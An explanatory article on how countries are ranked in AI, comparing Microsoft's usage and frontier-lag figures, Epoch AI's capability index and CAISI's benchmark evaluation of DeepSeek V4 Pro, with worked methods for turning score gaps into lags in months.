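# Which country leads in AI? Why rankings by model quality and by use give different answers

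## What does it mean to say that one country leads in AI?

Governments, companies and researchers rank countries in artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways. Some rankings compare the most capable AI systems each country's developers have built. Others compare how much computing power a country has, how many of its people and firms use AI, or which AI systems its armed forces have in service. A country can come first on one of these measures and twentieth on another. Most discussion concerns the United States and China.

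Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, whose first edition came out in late 2025, contains two rankings that disagree. For one, Microsoft estimated how many months each country's best AI model was behind the best in the world, which was then GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI. Only seven countries had a model among the top 200. For the other, Microsoft estimated what share of each country's working-age people use AI. The months below and China's usage share are as reported in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The other shares and the ranks come from *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the usage estimates.

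| Country | Best model's distance from the world's best | Working-age people using AI | Rank in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 months | 26.3% | 23rd |
| China | 5.3 months | 15.4% | outside the top 30 |
| South Korea | 5.9 months | 25.9% | 25th |
| France | 7.0 months | 40.9% | 5th |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 months | 36.4% | 8th |
| Canada | 7.8 months | 33.5% | 13th |
| Israel | 11.6 months | 33.9% | 12th |
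| United Arab Emirates | no model in the top 200 | 59.4% | 1st |
| Singapore | no model in the top 200 | 58.6% | 2nd |
| Norway | no model in the top 200 | 45.3% | 3rd |

The three countries with the best models have the lowest usage among the seven that build them, and the three countries with the highest usage in the world have no model in the top 200. Both can be true because someone in Dubai, for example, can use ChatGPT whether or not an Emirati company has built anything comparable. China's 15.4% is the least reliable figure in the table, because Microsoft estimates use mainly from activity on Windows computers, and Misra and colleagues caution that their data for China are incomplete. The usage figures also change quickly. For example, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the UAE at 64.0% for the second half of 2025.

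### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

A model is the trained program that an AI product runs on. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that has run on several models, including GPT-5. Developers make a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters or weights, until it performs well on a large body of text and other data. The models in these rankings are mostly language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text, including computer code.

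A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models. Microsoft based its ranking on Artificial Analysis's scores from seven benchmarks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Exaone 4.0 Just Six Months Behind GPT-5*. Artificial Analysis is a company that evaluates models. The benchmarks include SciCode and LiveCodeBench, which test programming, and MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which test knowledge. "Best model" in the table therefore means best at roughly this kind of work. Excellent software for steering drones or reading X-rays would not raise a country's rank.

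The frontier is the highest measured general capability at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near it. Microsoft uses the term broadly, describing the best models of all seven countries as frontier-level. One of these is Jamba Large 1.7, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. CTech's *Israel among global AI leaders, Microsoft report* identifies it as the model 11.6 months behind GPT-5. The frontier also moves, so a distance from it needs a date. Microsoft's table describes the autumn of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. By June 2026, Epoch AI had scored a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161, and several Chinese models above GPT-5.

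Rankings of this kind normally date a model from its release, when people outside the company can first use it. Many models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the parameters private and sells access over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Others are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the parameters and anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and several other leading Chinese models are open-weight. The division between closed and open-weight models does not exactly match the one between American and Chinese models, since OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and the Chinese company Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through an API.

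Open weights let people use a model without going through its developer. A ministry in Brazil can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines without sending any data to China, and the developer may never know. The ministry also gives up little capability, since Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

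### What a ranking can compare

The United States has led for years when countries are compared by their best single model. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. People usually mean this comparison when they talk about a race, and it depends on one model from each country.

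Counting good models gives a different picture from ranking countries by their best model, because a count rewards depth. In Epoch's scores through mid-2026, four Chinese developers (Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek) each had a model between 149 and 154 on the ECI. All four scored slightly above Grok 4.3 Beta, from the American company xAI, at 148.9, although the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. Other American firms would still be ahead if the leading American developer fell behind, and China would lose almost nothing if its own leading developer did. A ranking by best model shows neither fact. The difficulty with counts is deciding which models to include. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relies on a list of notable models that Epoch compiles by hand, choosing them for technical advance, historical importance or citations, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not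 a census.

Computing power matters both for training models and for running them. Microsoft cites International Energy Agency estimates that the United States has 53.7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China has 31.9. Together they have about 86% of the world's total, so the American share is roughly 54% and the Chinese share 32%. Gigawatts measure electricity, so the figures don't show how much calculation each country's chips do per watt, and data centres also serve ordinary websites and storage. The figures also count data centres by location rather than ownership, so an American company's data centre in Norway adds to Norway's total, even if most of its customers are in Germany.

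Measures of AI use count different things. Microsoft's shares count people, so a student who asks a chatbot about homework and an engineer who works with one all day each count as one user. Business surveys count firms, and a firm may qualify because one department has tried a tool. A country can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, many people may use chatbots privately in a country whose factories and banks have changed very little.

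Military use is even less closely tied to the quality of the best model. It depends on whether units have a system in service and use it routinely. An army must first buy the system, connect it to its own data and equipment, and train people on it, and a country with a weaker model could complete those steps sooner. *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of its first report, describes one index each for frontier models, infrastructure and civilian use, but Microsoft has no index for military use.

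Many other publishers combine such measures into a single national score, so much of a country's rank depends on which measures they include. The Federal Reserve (2025) compared several such indices and found China just below the United States on some and well below most advanced economies on others.

### Ranks, score gaps and time gaps

People who agree to compare countries by their best models can still report the result in three ways. A rank gives only the order. A score gap is the difference in points on a benchmark or index. A time gap is how long one country trails another on that measure, which is one country's lag and the other's lead.

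A country's lead can look small when measured in test points but large when measured in time. Suppose Country A's best model scores 80 on a test in January and A gains one point every three months, reaching 84 the following January, when Country B's best model scores 81. B is second and only three points behind, a gap of less than 4%. But it is nine months behind, because A already had a model that scored 81 the previous April.

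Now suppose that A had risen much faster over the same year, from 44 to 84, gaining ten points every three months, and that B's best model scores 74. B is still second. The score gap has grown from three points to ten, but the lag has shrunk to three months because A reached 74 only in October. The same score gap means a longer lag when the leader is improving more slowly.

The pace of AI progress varies. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. A seven-point gap equals six months of progress at 14 points a year, but 14 months at 6 points a year.

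Much of the disagreement in news coverage about how close China is comes from mixing these measures. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, wrote that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had collapsed to 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a public leaderboard on which people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 there and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would keep the models in the same order and the same distance apart, but it would cut the percentage gap to 1.6%. By the usual formula for ratings of this type, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. That small advantage is compatible with a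 lag of several months.

A lag between existing models does not by itself show how soon a country's next model will arrive or how good it will be. When Microsoft put South Korea's best model, LG's Exaone 4.0, 5.9 months behind GPT-5, the president of LG AI Research told The Asia Business Daily that a Korean model at GPT-5's level could therefore appear within six months. That inference needs more evidence than Microsoft's comparison, which covered models that already existed.

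### Which country a model belongs to

Ranking countries by their models requires assigning each model to a country. Epoch AI uses the country of the organisation that developed the model. This is easy for most models, since OpenAI is clearly American and DeepSeek is clearly Chinese. It is harder for the Gemini models because their developer, Google DeepMind, began in London and still has its headquarters there, but belongs to Google, an American company.

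Epoch AI changed its country labels for the Gemini models, though the models themselves stayed the same. It marked them as both American and British in a table with models up to December 2025, but as American only in a later table with models up to June 2026.

The United Kingdom's rank depends almost entirely on this choice. Microsoft's summary names no British model, but the 7.7-month lag almost certainly describes the best model from a British developer other than Google DeepMind, with Gemini counted as American. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for months when the *AI Diffusion Report* came out. Epoch AI scored its June 2025 version at 146.2 on the ECI and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 138.5, a difference larger than the uncertainty in either score. Microsoft used other benchmarks and a slightly later version of the DeepSeek model, but a ranking that treated Gemini as British would still very probably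 have put the United Kingdom second, ahead of China.

The effect would have been larger a few weeks later, after Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Epoch scored it at 154.0, well above the 150.2 of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Counting Gemini as purely British would have put the United Kingdom in first place. Epoch's finding that every frontier model since 2023 was American depends on treating models labelled both American and British as American.

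The right label for Gemini depends on the purpose. There is a strong case for crediting London with part of Gemini if the purpose is to show where the skill to build such models exists. The American label fits better if the purpose is to show which company decides who may use the model, or which government has the most leverage over that company. The choice of label hardly affects the comparison between the United States and China. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the best American score in late November 2025 would have been about four points lower, and OpenAI made up roughly half of that difference with GPT-5.2 about three weeks later.

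## How is a difference in test scores turned into a lag in months?

To convert a difference in scores into months, researchers find the date when the leader first reached the follower's current score and count the months since then. That date is hard to determine because models come out at irregular intervals, two models rarely have exactly the same score, and every score is an estimate. Researchers handle these problems differently, which can change the lag by several months even when the scores are the same.

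### Frontiers rise in steps

A country's frontier on a given date is the highest score of any model its developers have released by then. It never falls, because a weaker new model doesn't change the highest score. It stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps when a new model beats that score.

For example, in Epoch AI's scores of September 2026, the American frontier stood at 142.7 from 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, until Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 on 31 March 2025. OpenAI's o3 raised it to 147.1 on 16 April. It then rose by less than half a point before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

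Suppose a Chinese model scores 146. The highest American score jumped from below 146 to above it on 16 April 2025, so an analyst can count the lag from the last American record-holder that scored lower (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or from the first that scored higher (o3). Counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro makes the lag 16 days longer. The difference can be several months when the leading country's releases are far apart.

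### Backward, forward and trend lag

Let L(t) be the leader's frontier on date t and F(t) the follower's. The backward lag is how long ago the leader had the level that the follower has now:

backward lag on date t = t − s, where s is the last date on which L(s) ≤ F(t)

With stepped frontiers, this formula starts the clock when the leader releases its first better model. The forward lag is how long the follower will need to reach the level that the leader has now:

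forward lag on date t = u − t, where u is the first date on which F(u) ≥ L(t)

The backward lag can be calculated from existing models, but the forward lag can only be forecast until the follower releases a model that catches up. The figure in news reports that a country is "seven months behind" is nearly always the backward lag.

The trend lag replaces the steps with straight lines fitted to each country's record-setting models. Suppose the leader's line is ℓ(t) = a + bt and the follower's is f(t) = c + dt, with time in months. The leader's line passed the follower's present level at time (f(t) − a)/b. Subtracting that from t gives:

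trend lag on date t = (ℓ(t) − f(t)) / b

The trend lag is the gap in points divided by the number of points the leader gains per month. If the two trend lines are parallel, it is the same on every date; otherwise it grows or shrinks over time.

If both frontiers rise smoothly, the forward lag measured today equals the backward lag on the day the follower reaches the leader's present score. Suppose today is date t and the follower will reach that score on date u. The forward lag today is u − t. On date u, the follower will have the score the leader had on date t, so its backward lag will also be u − t.

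For example, if the leader is seven points ahead and gains 14 points a year, the backward lag today is six months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it needs 8.4 months to gain those seven points, so the forward lag is 8.4 months. By then the leader will have gained another 9.8 points, and the backward lag will also have grown to 8.4 months. The forward lag is longer than today's backward lag because the follower is slower. If both countries improved at the same speed, the two lags would be equal.

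The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated all of these for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Using a preliminary ECI score, scaling01 placed the model between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Method | Lag |
|---|---|
| Backward, from the first better American model (GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026) | 4.4 months |
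| Backward, from the last American model that was no better (GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026) | 5.3 months |
| Trend, between lines fitted to each country's best models | 6.1 months |
| Forward, to the estimated level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months |

scaling01 prefers the trend lag because it doesn't depend on which neighbouring model starts the clock, and because it shows whether the gap is growing. The drawback, which scaling01 also points out, is that a fitted line hides sudden changes. If Kimi K3 marked a real break from earlier Chinese progress, a line drawn mostly through older models would be slow to show it.

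The 11 months in the last row run from Mythos Preview's release on 7 April 2026 to 7 March 2027, when the Chinese trend line is forecast to reach that model's level. Counted from 16 July 2026, the same forecast gives a lag of 7.7 months. A forward lag therefore needs a stated starting date.

### Epoch AI's lag between the United States and China

The best-known figure, an average Chinese lag of seven months, comes from Epoch AI and is a backward lag. The analysis dates from around the start of 2026 and includes models released up to mid-December 2025.

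Epoch AI first lists the models that had their country's highest ECI score when they came out. It drops the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B for the United States and Baichuan1-7B for China, because the data begin in January 2023 and these two were probably not at the frontier. Then, for every day when both countries have a score, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last time the best American score was the same or lower. The time since then is that day's lag. Two scores count as the same if they are within one point of each other.

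The published range of four to 14 months shows how the daily lag varied between 2023 and 2025. It isn't a margin of error for the average lag.

The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By Epoch AI's rule, no Chinese model caught up with it until May 2024, 14 months later. Epoch AI's earlier comparison, from October 2025, named DeepSeek-V2 as the model that did, although it scored 125 against GPT-4's 126. The two counted as level because the difference was not statistically significant. On the September 2026 scores, the two models are 1.6 points apart, which is outside the one-point tolerance. The first Chinese model within one point of GPT-4 is then Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, which makes the lag nearly 15 months.

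The published minimum lag of four months is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's stated rule. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, with a score of 139.3 in Epoch AI's table. The best American score had been o1-mini's 136.4 until o1 came out on 17 December 2024 with 142.3. The rule as worded counts from the last date when the best American model scored no higher than R1. That was mid-December, so the lag on R1's release day was about one month. Counting from o1-mini's release in September 2024 gives 4.3 months, which is closer to the published minimum, so Epoch AI may have started there, at least for some days. The choice of starting point changes the lag on R1's release day by more than three months.

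A daily lag also grows between Chinese records. The best Chinese score stays the same, so the lag rises by one day per day until a new Chinese model matches a later American one. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking reached 145.26 on 25 July, and by 1 December the best Chinese score was only 0.02 points higher. Over those four months the lag, counted from the first better American model, rose from 3.3 months to 7.5. A single measurement therefore depends on the date it is taken. Averaging over many days reduces this effect, provided that the period includes enough releases.

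Kimi K3 is a more recent example of the same pattern. On Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026 it scores 157.3, still between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6). The one-point rule gives a lag of 4.4 months on the day of its release and 5.9 months by 1 September, when it was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in the data.

### The lag on 1 December 2025

On 1 December 2025, the highest Chinese score in Epoch AI's table was 145.28, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. At the start of April that year, the best American model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.03. On 16 April, OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.76. That is 1.48 points above Qwen3-Max, too far to count as equal, so the lag on 1 December is measured from o3's release, 229 days or 7.5 months earlier.

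Counting from the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro instead would give a lag of 8.2 months, so the choice of starting point matters little on this date. Revisions to the scores matter more. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as it adds benchmark results, and the scores of models released long ago can change by a point or two. On the September 2026 scores, Qwen3-Max falls to 143.82, and the best Chinese model on 1 December becomes DeepSeek-V3.2, released that day, with 146.47. That is within one point of o3's revised score of 147.06, so o3 counts as matched. The first American model more than a point ahead is then o3-pro, released on 10 June, and the lag drops to 5.7 months.

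Even that figure depends on a margin of 1.04 points, by which o3-pro, at 147.51, outscores DeepSeek-V3.2. With a slightly wider tolerance, DeepSeek-V3.2 would count as matching o3-pro too, and the lag would be measured from GPT-5's release on 7 August.

| Scores count as equal if they are within | First clearly better American model | Lag on 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | o3, 16 April | 7.5 months |
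| 1.0 points | o3-pro, 10 June | 5.7 months |
| 1.1 points | GPT-5, 7 August | 3.8 months |

A tenth of a point has no practical meaning on this scale, but here it changes the lag by almost two months because the American frontier was nearly flat between April and August 2025. When the leader's score barely moves for months, a small change in the follower's score moves the matching date a long way. At other times, a larger change in score can leave the lag unchanged. The preliminary score that scaling01 used for Kimi K3 was 155.5, almost two points below Epoch AI's later one, but both fall between the scores of the same two OpenAI models, so the backward lags in the earlier table would be the same with either.

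### How uncertain scores widen a lag

Epoch AI publishes an interval around most scores. The interval for Qwen3-Max is unusually wide, from 139.81 to 153.20. The simplest way to see how this affects the lag is to recalculate it with each end of the interval in place of the central score, leaving every American score unchanged.

| Score assumed for Qwen3-Max | First American model more than one point better | Lag on 1 December 2025 |
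|---|---|---|
| 139.81 (lower end) | o1, 17 December 2024 | 11.5 months |
| 145.28 (central estimate) | o3, 16 April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| 153.20 (upper end) | none | 0 months |

At the upper end, Qwen3-Max would have been level with Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the world at that time, and China would have had no lag. Taken at face value, the table implies that China's lag was between zero and almost a year.

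That overstates the uncertainty, because China's position didn't depend on Qwen3-Max alone. If its true score were 139.81, the best Chinese model would be the next one down, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking at 145.26, and the lag would still be 7.5 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had almost the same score, 145.05, with a much narrower interval of 142.80 to 146.99. The ends of that interval give lags of roughly four to eight months, which is a more reasonable estimate of the uncertainty on that date.

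The American scores are uncertain too. The interval for o3 runs from 144.48 to 148.80. If o3's true score were at the lower end, Qwen3-Max would already have matched it, and the lag would have been less than six months.

Combining the worst case for one country with the best case for the other would stretch the lag further still, but that is a mistake, because the errors in the two scores are related. Epoch AI estimates all its scores together from overlapping sets of benchmarks. If it has misjudged how hard a benchmark is, the American and Chinese models that took it will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the difference between them may hardly change. In general, for two scores A and B:

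variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The last term measures how much the errors move together. If each score has a standard error of three points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 points, which is 3.6 months of progress at 14 points a year. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.3 points, or a little over a month.

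Epoch AI's own intervals suggest that shared error can be large. In its May 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Both intervals extend about three points below the score and 7.6 points above it, and the interval for GPT-5 is nearly the same. Most likely, the whole scale shifted from one re-estimate to another, which moved all three scores together. In the September data, GPT-5 is fixed at exactly 150 with no interval, and the interval for Kimi K2.6 has shrunk from 10.8 points to 3.2. Some of that reduction may be due to additional test results. But most of the uncertainty in May was about where both Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 stood on the scale, and anyone who treated their intervals as separate errors would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.5 might well be no better than Kimi K2.6.

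The proper method is to resample both countries' scores together, using a bootstrap. An analyst draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real set, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all, and estimates every model's score again. The analyst then rebuilds both frontiers and measures the lag between them. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 90% of the lags form a 90% interval. Each repetition estimates the American and Chinese scores from the same set of results, so shared errors cancel. It also selects the best Chinese model again, which allows for the possibility that Qwen3-Max wasn't the best one.

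Epoch AI gives no uncertainty interval for its seven-month average lag for China. The closest guide is its October 2025 comparison of open-weight and closed models, which found an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Even with almost three years of models, that average was uncertain by about two months either way. The average for China could be off by a similar amount, and the lag on any single day is less certain than a long-run average.

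### Why eight points came out as four months

In its later comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was an average of eight points behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026, with a 90% interval of seven to 11 points. It put the average lag at four months. But the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points take 6.9 months.

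Most of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI asks when the leading model was last "not significantly better" than the best open-weight model. Using the paired resampling described above, it counts the open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model that loses in 94 out of 100 has caught up. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag would be six months instead of four. The tolerance therefore shortens the lag by two months, which is equivalent to a little over two points at the frontier's usual speed. That makes it more generous than the one-point rule in the comparison of the United States and China. The score gap has no such tolerance because it is the average difference between the two frontiers.

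On 28 May 2026, the last day of the period, the best open-weight model in the table was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, and the best model overall was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4. At 14 points a year, that gap of 7.8 points corresponds to a lag of 6.6 months. A stricter method, which counts the time since the release of the first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6, gives a similar lag of 6.3 months. That model was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5.

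A tolerant rule may count Gemini 3 Pro as matched because its score is only 1.9 points higher. The lag would then be measured from GPT-5.2 Pro and would fall from more than six months to 5.5. If GPT-5.2 Pro also counts as matched, the lag would be measured from GPT-5.3 Codex and would fall to 3.7 months. The central scores don't show which of these models Epoch AI's test would count as matched, because that depends on the individual resamples.

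The remaining difference, between six months and 6.9, is small. Rounding could explain part of it, since both published averages are rounded and a gap of 7.5 points would correspond to a lag of only 6.4 months. The rest could arise because the two frontiers rise in steps. If both rose in regular steps at a constant speed, a strict average lag would equal the average gap divided by the speed. But only a handful of models held either record over the five months, so the result depends on when they were released. For instance, the Chinese open-weight frontier changed little between Kimi K2.5 on 27 January and the April releases, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind set several new records.

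The measured lag also depends on how it is averaged. The October 2025 comparison measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score level that closed models had reached, then averaged over levels, giving every point on the scale equal weight. The May 2026 comparison averaged over days. Suppose a follower reaches ten successive levels two months after the leader and the next two levels 14 months after. The average over levels is four months. An average over days would usually be higher, because the follower spends a long time below the last two levels and each of those days is included in the average.

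Epoch AI describes the four-month lag as slightly larger than the earlier one, which it rounds to three months. The two figures are weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind, because Epoch AI changed its method between them and four months is well inside the earlier interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

The same caution applies to comparing the four-month lag of open-weight models with the seven-month lag of Chinese ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the two figures cover different periods and use different tests, so they need not agree, and the difference between them doesn't show that China almost halved its lag by 2026. The Chinese average goes back to 2023 and includes the long wait to match GPT-4, while the four-month figure covers only five months of 2026 and uses the looser test of catching up. On the stricter test, the best open-weight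 models were six months behind in those five months, which is much closer to the Chinese average.

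## Why do tests of the same models give different lags?

DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released roughly two months earlier. A week later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published its own tests and found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was more than eight months old.

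The lags differ because DeepSeek and CAISI used different sets of tasks, and V4 Pro is much closer to the American frontier on some tasks than on others. DeepSeek and CAISI agree on the release dates and don't seem to disagree about individual scores. To check its own set-up, CAISI repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result.

### How CAISI turns many results into one score

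A test score depends on how hard the test is, so a student who gets 60% on a difficult exam may know more than one who gets 90% on an easy exam. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and CAISI applies it to AI by treating each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question.

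CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model, in which each task has a single number for its difficulty. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the pattern of successes and failures. For V4 Pro's evaluation, that pattern came from 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. The models don't all have to attempt the same tasks. For example, V4 Pro attempted only some of the tasks in CAISI's cyber benchmark, and CAISI used those results to estimate its score on the whole benchmark.

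The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out when their odds are divided, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

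V4 Pro scores 800 and Opus 4.6 scores 999, so Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before V4 Pro, scores 1260 and has 14 times V4 Pro's odds. The last three columns of this table show those ratios as chances of success.

| Model | CAISI score | Odds relative to V4 Pro | On a task V4 Pro solves 10% of the time | On one it solves 50% of the time | On one it solves 97% of the time |
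|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14 times | 61% | 93% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times | 26% | 76% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.7 times | 8% | 43% | 96% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. If the errors are independent, the difference between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro is 199 points, plus or minus 39, so Opus 4.6's odds are between 2.5 and 3.9 times V4 Pro's. Random error therefore can't explain why CAISI puts V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6 when DeepSeek's results put them level. The choice of benchmarks, which the margins don't account for, can explain the disagreement.

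The measured lag can also depend on how benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. Otherwise the largest benchmarks would dominate, since CAISI's cyber benchmark has 285 tasks and one of its mathematics tests has only 30. But equal weighting is also a choice, and it makes a single abstract reasoning test count as much as three mathematics tests together.

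### Saturated tests and held-out tests

In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks and at least 33 points below it on the other three.

| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
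| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but these tests are saturated. The best models solve almost every problem, which leaves little room for their scores to differ. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is one problem. In the one-parameter model, the information a task gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. A task the model solves half the time gives 0.25, almost nine times the 0.029 from a task it solves 97% of the time.

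V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by very different margins on two software benchmarks. It is seven points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real problems from public code projects. It is 34 points behind on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language and CAISI keeps the tasks private.

One possible cause is contamination, which happens when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model can score well by remembering answers, so its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. Developers can't train on PortBench because they don't have the tasks. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set is nearly as well protected, although a few outside organisations may have seen it.

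Contamination is unlikely to be the main reason for V4 Pro's results, though. V4 Pro's largest shortfall is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scores 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro. A weaker model from any country may do much worse on PortBench because the tasks are harder. To show contamination, researchers would need new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, and PortBench is a different kind of test.

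The choice of benchmarks explains more of the difference. DeepSeek's technical report includes none of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro is far behind. These carry half the total weight in CAISI's table (20% each for the cyber and abstract reasoning tests, and 10% for PortBench). Without them, V4 Pro would look roughly level with Opus 4.6, as it does in DeepSeek's results.

The eight-month figure also depends heavily on these tests. CAISI (2025) published GPT-5's scores on four of the benchmarks that it later used to test V4 Pro, as part of an earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 scored 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% on GPQA-Diamond and 92% on both SMT and OTIS-AIME. V4 Pro scored higher on all four. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, but V4 Pro could hardly be level with GPT-5 overall unless it did worse on other tests.

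Artificial Analysis (2026), the company whose scores Microsoft used for its ranking, found a similar pattern in April. The gap remained wide on the hardest tests of reasoning and programming. The three best open-weight models on its index, including V4 Pro, scored 34–36% on Humanity's Last Exam, while GPT-5.5 scored 44%.

### Objections to CAISI's figure

CAISI is an American agency comparing American models with Chinese ones, and outsiders can't repeat one of its most important tests. A commenter on the forum Hacker News raised this objection in a thread titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, writing that, on an uncharitable reading, American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter thought it more likely that V4 Pro was well tuned for public tests and weaker on unfamiliar tasks. But evaluators can bias a result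 by overlooking faults in their tests of some models more often than others, and the commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese agency had reached the opposite conclusion.

CAISI says in its report that it committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. That rules out running many tests and publishing only the nine on which V4 Pro looked worst, but CAISI could still have chosen tests that it expected to favour American models. Five of the nine benchmarks in its V4 Pro table were not in its table for Kimi K2 Thinking four and a half months earlier. Replacing saturated tests is reasonable, but each replacement is another chance for bias.

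The best check is a score from another organization. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.2, just below GPT-5 (150.0) and almost identical to GPT-5.4 mini (149.3). CAISI also considers these two American models the closest to V4 Pro. Counted from GPT-5's release, the lag is 8.5 months. Epoch AI's one-point tolerance would shorten it to 6.5 months, but neither figure is close to two months.

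Epoch AI is American too, but some Chinese experts describe similar weaknesses. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considers Chinese models broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities. But Yu pointed to weaknesses in more demanding reasoning and tool use, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These are roughly the areas where CAISI found V4 Pro furthest behind.

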